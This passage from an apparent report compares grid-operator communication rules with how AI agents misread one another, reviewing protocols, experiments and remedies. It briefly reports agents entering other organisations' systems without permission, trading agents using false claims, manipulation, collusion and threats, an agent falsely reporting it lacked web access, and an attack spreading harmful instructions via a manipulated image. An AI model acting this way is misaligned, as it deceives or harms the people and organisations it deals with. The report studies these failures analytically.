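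Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, explain why the second half would be difficult. A few enormous blackouts dominate the total, so the average size swings wildly from year to year. In western North America, blackouts above 100 MW occur about five times a year, with an average size of about 1,500 MW and a standard deviation of about 4,500 MW. The average over *y* years therefore has a standard error of

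4,500 / √(5*y*) MW

which is about 2,000 MW for one year and 640 MW for ten.

Suppose a reform halved the size of every blackout. The average would fall by 750 MW, but a comparison of the ten years before the reform with the ten years after would have a standard error of about 710 MW, so chance could easily hide the improvement or produce a false one. Researchers would need roughly 36 years of data on each side for the difference to reach two standard errors, and even that is optimistic for data with such extreme values.

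Counting blackouts is a more sensitive test than measuring their size. At five a year, researchers would expect about 50 in ten years, give or take seven, so a drop to 25 would stand out clearly but a drop to 40 would not. However, Hines and colleagues point out that reporting to NERC was largely voluntary until 2007, so the records probably became more complete in the same year the standards became enforceable. Better reporting could hide a real decline, especially among smaller blackouts.

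Supporters and critics have drawn conclusions from weaker evidence. *Restoring Faith in the Bulk-Power System* (McAllister and Dawson, 2010) observes that no outage like those of 1965, 1977 and 2003 had yet occurred where a company fully complied with the standards. But the standards had been in force for only three years, and at the rate of those three blackouts, the chance of going three years without one was over 80% even without reform. The Southwest blackout came a year after the paper. Power Magazine cites NERC data in which the load lost to transmission failures fell notably after 2003, but 2003 had the worst blackout in American history, so almost any later period would show a decline.

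NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) reports that transmission outages were becoming shorter and less severe. NERC's 2026 assessment again found measurable improvements, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). NERC also enforces the standards, so it is not a neutral judge of them, but its assessments do report problems. Utility Dive quotes the 2026 report on a transmission fault in February 2025 after which data centres dropped 1,800 MW of demand, more than in the Virginia event of 2024.

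None of these trends can be credited to a single rule. North American companies changed their tree trimming, training, relay settings and communication in the same years, while wind and solar power replaced many older power stations. ENTSO-E likewise credits the better handling of the 2021 split to lessons from 2006 and binding EU law in general. Success in preventing small blackouts could also mislead, because Carreras and colleagues note that some measures that prevent them can, after a delay, make large ones more likely. In IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark*, Dobson expects large blackouts to keep happening.

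### What compliance costs

The rule on spoken instructions is cheap. FERC estimated that it and a companion standard on communication equipment would add about 18,000 hours of paperwork across the industry, worth some $656,000. Companies objected more to the rule's strictness than to its cost. In comments that NERC (2013) published, one company argued that a zero-tolerance rule was wrong for routine calls and that repeating orders could make a tense situation worse. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* describes doubts about the need for three-part communication in routine operations as a prevalent theme. The strongest reason to require it in routine operations is that people under stress tend to fall back on habit, so operators who skip the repetition in routine calls may also skip it in an emergency.

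Complying with the whole set of standards costs far more. The Power Magazine review, whose author works for a compliance consultancy, puts the typical cost at $40,000 to $50,000 for a small company, presumably per year, and at hundreds of thousands of dollars for a large one. Fines had reached about $47.8 million by the end of 2016. Companies resented having to produce documents to prove what they already did well, and some handed the work to junior engineers or safety staff. In 2014, NERC began shifting to risk-based monitoring so that auditors would spend less time on companies that could do little harm.

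The energy lawyer Huntoon argues that mandatory standards have had little measurable effect on reliability and can prevent relatively few outages. He says regulators should start from the actual causes of outages and weigh costs against benefits. The statistics do show little measurable effect, but they are so erratic that even a large benefit could go undetected.

By a rough estimate, the standards would pay for themselves if they prevented one blackout like that of 2003 every 20 to 50 years. FERC counted 1,279 companies subject to the rule on spoken instructions, 934 of them small. At $45,000 for each small company and, say, $450,000 for each of the others, compliance would cost about $200 million a year. The 2003 blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. This estimate leaves out the cost of new equipment and the benefit of preventing smaller outages.

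## How AI agents misread one another: protocols and experiments

When grid operators telephone a neighbouring company's control room, they speak to someone in the same trade who often follows the same rulebook. By contrast, two AI agents may run on different models with different instructions and tools, and agents exchange most of their information in ordinary language. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, attributes miscoordination within one organisation mainly to handoffs, when one agent acts on a wrong interpretation of the context another agent held. Most studies count misreadings together with lost messages, ignored messages and other mistakes, so it is hard to establish how often agents misread one another.

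### What passes between agents

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent and a billing agent, both of which try to give customers the right refund. A customer complains about a faulty €80 kettle. The support agent refunds the money and marks the complaint "resolved", meaning refunded. The billing agent takes "resolved" to mean only that the conversation with the customer is closed, so when it finds that the complaint was justified, it pays the €80 again.

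In a free-text message to the billing agent, the support agent could have explained what it meant by "resolved", but it was not required to. A structured field might accept only "open", "pending" or "resolved", which would prevent spelling mistakes but still leave "resolved" undefined.

Agents can also misread tool results and shared files. The refund tool might return "success" once the bank has accepted the request, and the agent might assume the money has arrived. A shared list of refunded customers might be correct in the morning but wrong by the afternoon because the bank has returned one of the payments. An agent that then relies on the list treats old data as current, as TenneT did in 2019.

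### What MCP and A2A specify

Two open protocols now carry much of the traffic between AI agents and the systems they work with. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, in November 2024, and Google launched the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. *Semantic Consensus* (Acharya, 2026) reports that by February 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 97 million times a month.

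Under MCP, a tool's provider gives it a name, a plain-language description and a schema listing its inputs and their types. The 2025 versions also allow an optional schema for the tool's output, so that software can reject a result with a missing field or with text where a number belongs. Providers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, but an agent should treat these labels as hints unless it trusts the provider. The shop's refund tool could follow all these rules and still return "success" without making clear whether any money had moved.

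A2A covers the exchange between agents. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills in words, and agents send one another messages containing text, files or structured data. In the 2025 versions, each piece of work is a "task" that moves through fixed states, including "working", "input required", "completed" and "failed". These states improve on free text, and "input required" gives an agent a formal way to ask a question before continuing. But "completed" records only that the agent doing the work considers it finished. The companies involved have to agree on what finishing a task such as a refund includes. A2A also does not require a receiving agent to confirm how it understood a request.

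Like a grid file with every number in the right field, a message can therefore be valid under both protocols while its sender and receiver disagree about what it means or what to do next. Acharya concludes that the protocols let agents communicate but don't ensure that they agree on what they are doing. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found supporting evidence in an experiment with agents that had different owners. Replacing A2A connections with a simple message relay did not systematically change the outcomes, and the failures came from the content of the messages.

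### KQML, FIPA-ACL and the problem of checking beliefs

Earlier researchers tried to standardise more than the format. In the early 1990s, a programme funded by the American defence research agency produced KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. A KQML message had a label for its purpose, such as "tell" or "achieve", and a field called "ontology", which named the vocabulary its terms came from. In the shop, that field could have pointed both agents to one definition of "resolved", if someone had written it and both companies behind the agents had adopted it.

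The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an industry body, followed in 1997 with a language called FIPA-ACL, which defined each type of message in a formal logic of belief and intention. An agent could properly send an "inform" message only if it believed the statement, did not think the receiver already had a view on it, and intended the receiver to believe it.

In 1998, the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody could check whether an agent complied with a standard that defined messages by the sender's beliefs. An agent built by another company might send "inform: the refund is paid" even if nothing inside it corresponded to a belief, and no outsider could show that it had broken the standard. Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create instead. An agent that reports a refund as paid would then be answerable for the payment, and a bank statement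 could show whether it was made.

It is still difficult to tell how a language model interpreted a message, because the reasoning it writes out is not a dependable record of its interpretation. Researchers have therefore looked for misreading by classifying failures in transcripts and by testing what a receiving model does.

### Failures in transcripts

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems. Six experts read about 150 transcripts of agent teams working on programming and mathematics problems and identified 14 kinds of failure. Three annotators refined the definitions until they agreed closely on which labels applied. A language model, OpenAI's o1, then labelled a larger collection, for a total of 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent systems. On a test set, its labels matched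 the experts' 94% of the time, though it missed about a quarter of the failures the experts had marked.

Acharya, citing MAST, attributes about 37% of failures to "inter-agent misalignment". The October 2025 version of the MAST paper gives 32.3%, compared with 44.2% for system design faults and 23.5% for poor checking of results. The table divides the 32.3% into six parts, and its right-hand column is an inference from what each label covers.

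| Failure | Share of all failures | Could it be a misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions do not match the agent's own reasoning | 13.2% | No |
| Agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Sometimes |
| Agent does not ask about something unclear | 6.8% | Often |
| Conversation restarts and loses its progress | 2.2% | No |
| Agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Rarely |
| Agent withholds useful information | 0.8% | Indirectly |

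If every case of drifting and of failing to ask began with a misreading, misreadings would account for 14.2% of failures. Probably only some did, but misreadings may also appear under other labels. In one of the paper's examples, a supervising agent told a phone agent to log in to an app with an email address as the username. The phone agent had just looked up the app's documentation, which defined the username as the account's phone number. The login failed, and the phone agent asked for the "correct" username and password without mentioning the definition. Cemri and colleagues label this as withheld information. It was also a semantic mismatch over the word "username", which the phone agent would have resolved by sharing the definition.

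The software engineer Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, argues that failures between agents are the hardest to repair and need structural remedies, because rewriting an agent's role description helps with design faults but does not help the agent work out what another one needs to know. Cemri and colleagues report that one structural change to ChatDev, a simulated software company, raised its success rate by 9.4%. The change gave the final word to the agent playing the chief executive. It addressed the problem of an agent ending conversations without authority, rather than agents misinterpreting one another.

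All of these transcripts come from models that newer ones have replaced, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the proportions may well be different today. A later study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern, partly because it looked at another kind of task. It examined 3,211 failed discussions in which several agents debated a question over a number of rounds. Most failures involved agents that settled on an answer too early or did not correct an error. Agents in such a debate may fully understand one another and still agree on something false.

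### Testing what the receiver understood

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that an agent may misinterpret a message while believing it has understood. The two agents' understandings of the task can then diverge without any sign in the log. One suggested check is to ask an agent to explain what it currently knows about the state of the task.

In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open-weight models could identify the task set by each of 6,629 short factual questions. Each model chose between the intended task, a closely related one and "none of these". One related task was to name a category when the question called for a particular person or thing. The models answered the questions in a separate call, so the researchers could tell whether a model had misunderstood a question or had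 understood it but didn't know the answer.

The models misread between 1.7% and 10.7% of the same messages. Part of this spread came from the test, because the worst model, Nemotron, did badly when the right option was last in the list. When the right option was first or second, the worst model still misread 3.8 times as many messages as the best.

Misreading caused few of the wrong answers. The model understood the task but failed in 56.4% of cases, and it misread the task but passed in 1.4%. Since 32% of misreadings passed, misreadings made up about 1.4 / 0.32 = 4.4% of cases. About 3% of cases therefore had both a misreading and a wrong answer, which is roughly one in twenty of all wrong answers. Ordinary testing that checked only the answers would have counted nearly a third of the misreadings as successes.

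Low rates can still add up. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a chain of four ordinary exchanges with an AI agent on at least one side of each, where every exchange adds a small misunderstanding. If an agent misreads a share *p* of messages, and nobody corrects a mistake, the chance that at least one of four exchanges goes wrong is

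1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

which is 7% for the best of the five models and 36% for the worst. Messages in real work are longer than these questions and may be easier to misread, but agents at work can also notice and repair an error, so the true figure could lie on either side.

Yang and colleagues also had a model rewrite each message, with guidance about which features of wording tended to cause misreading. The misreading rate fell from 4.16% to 2.31%. In 97% of these rewrites, the model kept the question and added a line stating the kind of answer wanted, such as the name of a fashion designer. Telling the rewriting model which model would receive the message made almost no further difference. This is some evidence that wording can help, at least for single requests. The share of wrong answers fell by only one percentage point, which would make sense if most of them had other causes.

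### Conventions that nobody stated

Agents misread one another more easily when a task needs a convention and nobody has supplied one. In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to find a way through a six-by-six maze. Each saw about half of the squares, and both had to agree on every move. They could write whatever they liked to each other for up to 50 turns. The researchers tested 32 models, each first alone with all the information and then paired with a copy of itself.

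The score was the fraction of the shortest path that the pair covered, so a pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step path scored 0.75. Half of the models solved the mazes almost perfectly when they worked alone and could see the whole map, but nearly all did worse in pairs. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 when paired with a copy of itself, while the smaller gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.39.

One conversation between two copies of grok-3 shows how a pair could fail. The first agent to speak gave positions as (row, column), and the second gave them as (column, row). The maze began at (1,1) and ended at (5,5), which read the same both ways, so comparing the start and the goal did not reveal the difference. The second agent saw a wall below the start, in row 2, column 1, and reported it at (1,2). The first agent could see that row 1, column 2 was open, but it accepted the report over its own correct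 view, much as AEP came to doubt its own fault record in 2003. The two then agreed to move down, into the wall. The first agent had also made an error unrelated to the coordinates, describing the square below the start as open when its map did not show that square.

Strong models tended to prevent such confusion in their first message. o3 began by stating that positions were (row, column) and that counting started at zero in the top left corner. When paired with gpt-4.1-mini, o3 helped the pair score 0.77 if it spoke first, but they scored only 0.62 if gpt-4.1-mini did, because o3 then partly copied its partner's looser style. Across a large sample of conversations, pairs that established such common ground did better even after the researchers controlled for model type and path length. Davidson and colleagues do not report what share of the failures came from clashing conventions, and most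 of the models they tested date from 2025.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could not agree on anything in advance. In their simplest game, one agent sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and its partner has to guess which. The agent that sees the animal can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or remove the wall and lose 5 points. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either agent can also withdraw for a small reward.

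Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If the partner reads the light as intended with probability *p*, signalling earns on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

so signalling pays only if *p* is above 75%. With no agreed code, *p* is about 50% and signalling earns nothing on average.

Many models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat. In one game, it acknowledged in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, then matched "on" with the first option named. Its partner, GPT-5.2, took "light on" to be the natural sign for a dog. Some other models switched the light on whichever animal they saw, so the light carried no information. When GPT-5.2 learned that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%, and always switched the light on.

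Models can get different results even from a rule that looks obvious. Some ranked cat before dog and on before off, which pairs "cat" with "on". Others put off before on, as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". In German, *Hund* comes before *Katze*, so an agent that read the rules in German and ranked the animals alphabetically could reverse the code.

Newer models have not clearly solved this problem. With more time to reason, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, played the original game almost perfectly. Telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions made them remove the wall consistently, but in other games it kept them from developing a useful convention during play.

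The light game exaggerates the problem, since agents at work can usually ask for clarification. The mazes are closer to ordinary conditions in this respect, but many agents didn't ask about notation even when they could.

The same kind of failure appeared in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Some agents treated a hint about a card as a signal to play it, but the agents giving the hints did not use them that way. RWE and E.ON Netz seem to have differed similarly in 2006 over whether a telephone call was a warning or information.

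### Ambiguous, incomplete and unsent messages

Other researchers introduce faults on purpose and observe how far the damage spreads. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 types of fault, several of them concerning meaning, on three designs of agent team. One fault replaced a clear instruction, such as "Sort by revenue descending", with "Organize the data appropriately", which left each agent to guess. Another told an agent to accept everything from one particular agent as true.

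Teams in which later agents could send work back withstood more than 40% of the faults that made teams collapse when work passed only one way. More advanced models were not always more robust. They reasoned better about meaning but followed corrupted instructions more faithfully. The researchers planted the faults, so these results measure how teams cope with ambiguity, not how often it arises.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, dropped or cut short messages between agents across more than 29,000 runs. About 80% of the runs in which a fault took effect ended in failure. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. That share rose to 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing, because the remainder was still a well-formed message and the next agent treated it as complete.

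Most of these are data failures under the definition used for grids, because comparing interpretations would not supply the missing content. The agents misread what remains by treating it as complete, much as MISO misread a missing database entry in 2003.

Team structure mattered much more than the choice of model. Teams with a flat structure, in which an agent could often get the same evidence by a second route, completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, while teams organised as a chain or a hierarchy completed just over 3%. Switching to the flat structure fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed cases, while switching models fixed at most 4.5%. The second route helped only if the fault had not reached it too, which is also why TenneT's two identical readings from one instrument failed as a safeguard.

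Some failures happen before an agent writes anything. *Communication Boundary Failures in Multi-Agent Language Models*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, is about how agents decide whether to act alone, wait or send a message, and to whom. It describes five ways this decision can go wrong and gives a small artificial example of each. For instance, an agent may judge a message by how informative it is in general, and so not send a dull fact that one particular colleague needs. A better vocabulary would do little about four of the five failures. The other, "wording leakage", is the only one that comes close to misreading: a change of wording that should make no difference alters what the system does.

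### Detecting conflicts before agents act

Software might prevent clashes between agents that interpret a shared goal differently by comparing their intentions before they act. Acharya, an independent researcher, built such a system, the Semantic Consensus Framework. Each agent registers what it is about to do, which records it will affect and what state it expects to leave them in. The framework checks these entries against a model of the company's procedures, which lists the states that can't hold at the same time and the terms that mean the same thing. If two intended actions conflict, the framework first applies company policy, then compares the agents' authority, and then uses the order in which they registered. If none of these resolves the conflict, a human decides.

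In the paper's leading example, a support agent marks a ticket "resolved with refund" while a compliance agent puts a hold on the same customer's account. The two agents use different tools and change different records, so checking the format of either record reveals no error. The agents may not have misread each other, though. They might understand "refund" and "hold" the same way but not know what the other is doing. The framework checks for incompatible actions, whatever their cause.

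The evaluation consisted of 600 simulated runs without language models. Acharya wrote four business procedures, for payments, customer support, order fulfilment and software development, each with four to six agents. A program generated the agents' actions, with settings meant to imitate three popular agent frameworks. Four fifths of the runs used ordinary tasks. The rest were designed to produce as many conflicts as possible and included cases meant to mislead the detector, such as using both "clear" and "approved" for the same state. The scenarios draw on published accounts of failures, not recordings from companies.

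| Method | Conflicts detected | Alarms that were correct | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | None | No alarms | 0.2% |
| Format checks | 21.4% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Judge that reviews finished actions | 66.3% | 93.2% | 25.1% |
| Framework without the company model | 65.4% | 28.7% | 100% |
| Full framework | 65.2% | 27.9% | 100% |

The full framework missed about a third of the conflicts. Only 27.9% of its alarms were correct, or about 2.6 false alarms for each true one. Acharya defends this as a deliberate choice, since a false alarm only causes a retry while a missed conflict can ruin a whole workflow.

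The defence would be stronger if its alarms distinguished conflicts from harmless actions more reliably. The paper reports a conflict rate of 25.9%. If that rate and the accuracy of the alarms refer to the same units, then in every 1,000 interactions the framework would detect 169 of the 259 conflicts and raise about 436 false alarms among the 741 harmless interactions. It would therefore stop 65% of the conflicts and 59% of the harmless interactions. About 28% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 25.9% if alarms were raised at random.

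The perfect completion rate is also hard to reconcile with the missed conflicts. A workflow counts as complete if it ends in a valid state with no unresolved conflict, yet 34.8% of conflicts went undetected and none of them spoiled a run. Perhaps the framework blocked so many actions that it prevented many conflicts by accident, or perhaps the simulation counted only the conflicts it had found. The paper does not explain. Its baseline is unusually harsh as well, since almost no workflow succeeded without control, whereas the systems that Cemri and colleagues tested completed between 13% and 59% of their tasks. (The paper presents those results as failure rates in production, but they come from benchmarks.)

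Two of the comparisons are still informative. Adding the company's vocabulary did not make the alarms more accurate, although Acharya expected it to help where staff use many words for the same thing. The judge detected about as many conflicts as the framework and raised far fewer false alarms, but it reviewed actions only after the agents had carried them out. The judge's accuracy was an assumption taken from an industry report, so this comparison is only suggestive. Checking before acting may have produced most of the benefit, and a more accurate checker used at the same point might do better.

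### Agents with different owners

Unlike agents inside one company, agents with separate owners have no shared management. The best recent evidence on them comes from Shekkizhar and colleagues, who recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios with models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent had its own documents, tools and instructions, which the others could not see. The researchers sorted the failures they observed into 20 kinds but made no claim about how often they occur.

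In several of these failures, an agent was wrong about what another agent had. In a legal scenario, an agent said that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent in its directory had the report and nobody had asked for it. Some agents asked others to analyse documents that only the requesting agent had. Others acted on approvals that had lapsed, which is a freshness error if the agent thought the approval was still valid.

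In all those runs, no agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. One agent reported that it could not access the web because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. The rest of the team accepted this and stopped trying. They had understood the claim correctly, but it was false. The protocol has no step that compares what two agents believe or what each of them files. The more successful agents made this comparison themselves by reading out the terms they were about to record so that the other side could object, which resembles the three-part communication of grid operators.

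The agents' owners also have separate interests, and an observer can easily mistake deception for misunderstanding. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents traded on behalf of different principals in a simulated market, and 12.6% of their emails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. A lie succeeds only if the receiver understands it as the sender intended. Clearer definitions would not prevent it, so these cases belong under conflict rather than misunderstanding.

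Few incidents have been documented outside the laboratory, and those these studies mention are other kinds of failure. Shekkizhar and colleagues refer to cases OpenAI described in 2026, in which agents entered other organisations' systems without permission while pursuing their tasks, which is a failure of authorisation. Hayler and colleagues cite two Waymo driverless cars that failed to coordinate in 2024 as an example of agents that cannot settle who should go first. The cars had one owner, and they could have failed this way without either misreading the other.

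None of these studies documents a real cascade that began because AI agents misread one another. The closest cases are experiments in which researchers planted the fault or withheld the convention. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such cascades do not occur. The 2006 mismatch over the German line came to light because investigators obtained and published both companies' limits. When a failure occurs between two companies' agents, the records may be split between the companies, so that neither can see the whole failure.

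## Which grid remedies would work for networks of AI agents

The checks and rules that grid operators adopted rely on features of electricity grids, only some of which agent networks share. Hardly anyone has tried these remedies on AI agents, so most of the conclusions here are inferred from how each remedy works.

### Where agents differ from grid operators

Grid operators can check their measurements against totals fixed by physics, which is how Amprion and Swissgrid knew in January 2019 that some operator was using wrong data. Money and goods follow similar bookkeeping rules, but much of what agents exchange does not. For example, no total has to balance when one agent tells another that a contract is acceptable or that software is ready.

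Grid operators also have a limited number of things to name and few partners to agree with. ENTSO-E had 42 member companies in 2021, which makes 861 pairs, while a network of 10,000 agents has nearly 50 million pairs. Grid operators stay in business for decades and answer to regulators, whereas an agent's owner can replace the model behind it overnight. Davidson and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce a communication protocol on agents with several owners. This is probably too strong, because a marketplace can reject orders that aren't in its format, but it holds where no single party controls access.

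Agents may also have reasons to mislead. Hammond and colleagues expect that as AI systems become more capable, incentives to keep information private will limit communication more than technical constraints do. They also imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Every restaurant understands its booking correctly, but other customers still can't get those tables. Remedies for misreading don't help here, because they depend on senders wanting receivers to know the truth. Grid companies also have conflicting interests, as the dispute over the Spanish blackout showed, but meters record the power they deliver regardless of what they report.

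Many agents run on a few underlying models, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent misreads 5% of messages and a second agent, which is just as fallible, checks its reading. If their errors are independent, both misread the same message 0.25% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share is

0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95

which is 2.6% for a correlation of 0.5, and 5% for agents that always err together. On the other hand, copies find it easier to understand one another. In the maze experiments, Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between two copies of one model than between different models, after allowing for the models' strength. This suggests using the same model where agents need to share conventions, and different models where one has to check another.

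Agents have two advantages over grid equipment. Unlike a relay, they can ask what a message means. In one maze, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash objected to a move because it saw a wall on the square ahead. Its partner, xAI's Grok 3 Mini, replied that the map Gemini had shared showed the square as open, and Gemini looked again and agreed that it had misread the map. Agents can also usually wait. A grid has to balance supply and demand at every instant, while most orders, refunds and code changes can be paused for a few minutes with little harm.

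### Shared words, named owners and timestamps

A common vocabulary works if the things it names change slowly and somebody has the authority to define its terms. Agent networks meet these conditions in narrow fields such as orders, payments and appointments, but not in open-ended work. One of the nearest equivalents is the *ARD Specification*, a protocol that helps AI systems find tools, workflows and other agents. Its entries use JSON-LD, a data format in which a term can link to a published definition, so a receiver can look up what the term refers to. But the protocol doesn't govern what agents write to one another after they have found each other.

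Acharya's framework goes further, with a vocabulary that determines whether one agent's "resolved" and another's "completed" are the same state of a business process. Acharya advises companies to standardise their vocabulary before investing in complex models of their processes. The advice is sensible, but the simulations don't support it, because adding the vocabulary did not make the framework's alarms more accurate.

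In European grid models, each part of the network has a named owner, and only that company supplies the data for that part. An equivalent rule for agents would let only the warehouse's agent state the stock and only the bank's agent state that a payment has arrived. Most companies already keep such records, so the rule carries over well inside one organisation.

The rule matters more as more agents pass a fact along, because an agent that asks the fact's owner directly avoids the losses from each retelling. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each round whether it could still answer ten factual questions about each article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. Newer agents doing ordinary work should lose less, because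 the model is old and the researchers changed the style on purpose.

When a message passes between companies, the receiver also has to know whose agent sent it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents themselves, including identity binding. This links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, though perhaps only authorised parties could see the name. NIST, the American standards agency, is working on the same problem and has published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in a series on agents' identity and authorisation. The *ARD Specification* has its own rules for tying an entry to its publisher. But knowing who sent a message doesn't establish which facts the sender may state, so companies would also need a register of which facts each sender may state.

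Timestamps carry over to agent networks almost unchanged because they need only a clock and an estimate of how quickly a fact goes out of date. A stock count might be good for fifteen minutes and a price for a day. As on the grid, the timestamp has to record when the original measurement was made. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded agents acting on expired approvals, an error that an expiry time on each approval would address.

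Heartbeats, regular signals that a source is still working, would also work for AI agents, and a recent change to MCP may make them more necessary. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the July 2026 version of the protocol is stateless and no longer opens a session with a handshake. An agent therefore has no lasting session whose loss would signal that a tool has failed, so it would need a separate heartbeat or a timestamp on each result.

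### Second sources, sums and read-back

Agents that seem to have several independent sources often don't, because two agents may run on the same model or read the same database, much as TenneT's two readings came from one instrument. Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models and watching for agents whose behaviour is correlated. They also describe "ecosystem graphs", which map the data and models that AI products depend on and could reveal that two sources share an origin. In the experiments with delayed and dropped messages, teams with a second route to the evidence completed far more tasks, which supports the general idea of having more than one source.

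Conservation checks also work for AI agents that handle countable things. For example, opening stock plus deliveries minus shipments must equal current stock. In one of Acharya's cases, one agent allocates 50 units and another allocates 40 from the same stock of 60. Each request is possible by itself and both agents mean the same thing by "allocate", so a shared vocabulary would not reveal the problem, but adding the two requests shows that they exceed the stock.

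Judgements have no such sum. Software comes closest, because automated tests can show whether code runs, whatever the agent that wrote it meant by "ready". Hammond and colleagues also mention early work that builds artificial "conservation laws" into the way agents learn. These may make the agents' joint behaviour more predictable, but a receiver can't check a report against them.

Read-back, the three-part exchange that American grid operators use for instructions, may suit agents even better. It takes only a few seconds and some command of language, and agents can paraphrase easily. In the experiments with separately owned agents, the more successful ones already did something similar, though no rule required it.

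The main weakness of read-back is that a model may go along with whatever its partner writes. In one maze, a copy of Grok 3 gave up its correct view after a mistaken report, and a confirmation from an agent like that is worth little. Requiring the receiver to state what it will do next would probably help. For example, "I will pay the customer €80" is harder to confirm by mistake than "I understand that the complaint is resolved".

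### Monitoring, tests and limits on damage

Shared monitoring works only if operators let one another see the state of their systems. A company can require this of its own agents, but trade secrets and customers' privacy limit what it can share with other companies. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can't observe how its agent's messages affect someone else's agent. They propose that agents file incident reports about one another. They also suggest separate channels for agent traffic, so that a service could measure that traffic, or shut it off in an emergency without shutting out human customers.

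False reports could swamp an incident reporting system, and companies may worry that reporting incidents will hurt their reputation. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, to reduce that worry. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to build too few tools for monitoring and incident reporting, which may justify government support.

Conformity tests can check the syntax of an agent's messages much as they do for grid software. They can't check in the same way whether the agent understands its partners, because a model's answers vary from run to run and depend on the partner and on who writes first. Davidson and colleagues ran at least 50 dialogues for each mixed pairing and tested only selected pairs. Covering all 32 of their models in both orders would have required 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairings and more than 51,000 dialogues, and each new model would add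 at least 65 pairings. Testing different instructions and tools would multiply these numbers.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Hammond and colleagues think developers may need to coordinate their safety tests because their agents will interact, but that commercial sensitivity could prevent this. European grid operators likewise asked for tests with real grid models, then declined to supply the models. Certificates could still support narrower claims, and Chan and colleagues suggest revocable ones that state which tools an agent can use and how much autonomy its owner has authorised.

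Reserves and automatic cut-offs work without anyone understanding the problem, as long as there is a measurable quantity with a safe limit. Agents produce many such quantities, including money spent, orders placed and files deleted. Stock markets offer a precedent. On 6 May 2010, markets halted trading for a time when American shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes. Automated trading contributed to the crash, though later studies concluded that it was not the cause. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses for agents in safety-critical fields.

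Problems can spread quickly through a network of agents, which is a good reason to make such limits automatic. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of networks of up to a million agents in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions to all of them. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take 20 steps. The study tested an attack, but a misreading that agents pass on could spread in the same way.

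If thousands of agents stop buying at the same limit, a small disturbance can make them all stop at once, much as generators with similar settings disconnected together in Spain. Staggered limits would be safer as long as the agents that stop early don't push the others over their limits.

Agents also have a remedy that grids lack, because software can often undo an action. Chan and colleagues describe a system that returns an agent's environment to a saved state. Rollbacks can't reverse physical harm, and merchants may resist them because reversible orders make demand hard to predict. Rollbacks could also make developers and users careless.

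The verdicts in the table are inferences from the evidence above.

| Remedy | What it relies on | Do agent networks have it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Stable things to name, and somebody to define them | In narrow fields | Carries over in part |
| Named owner for each fact | One party entitled to state it | Yes for business records, given reliable identities | Carries over |
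| Timestamps and heartbeats | Clocks, and a known rate of change | Yes | Carries over |
| Independent sources | Sources that fail for different reasons | Often not, because of shared models and data | Carries over in part |
| Conservation checks | Quantities that must balance | Only for countable things | Carries over in part |
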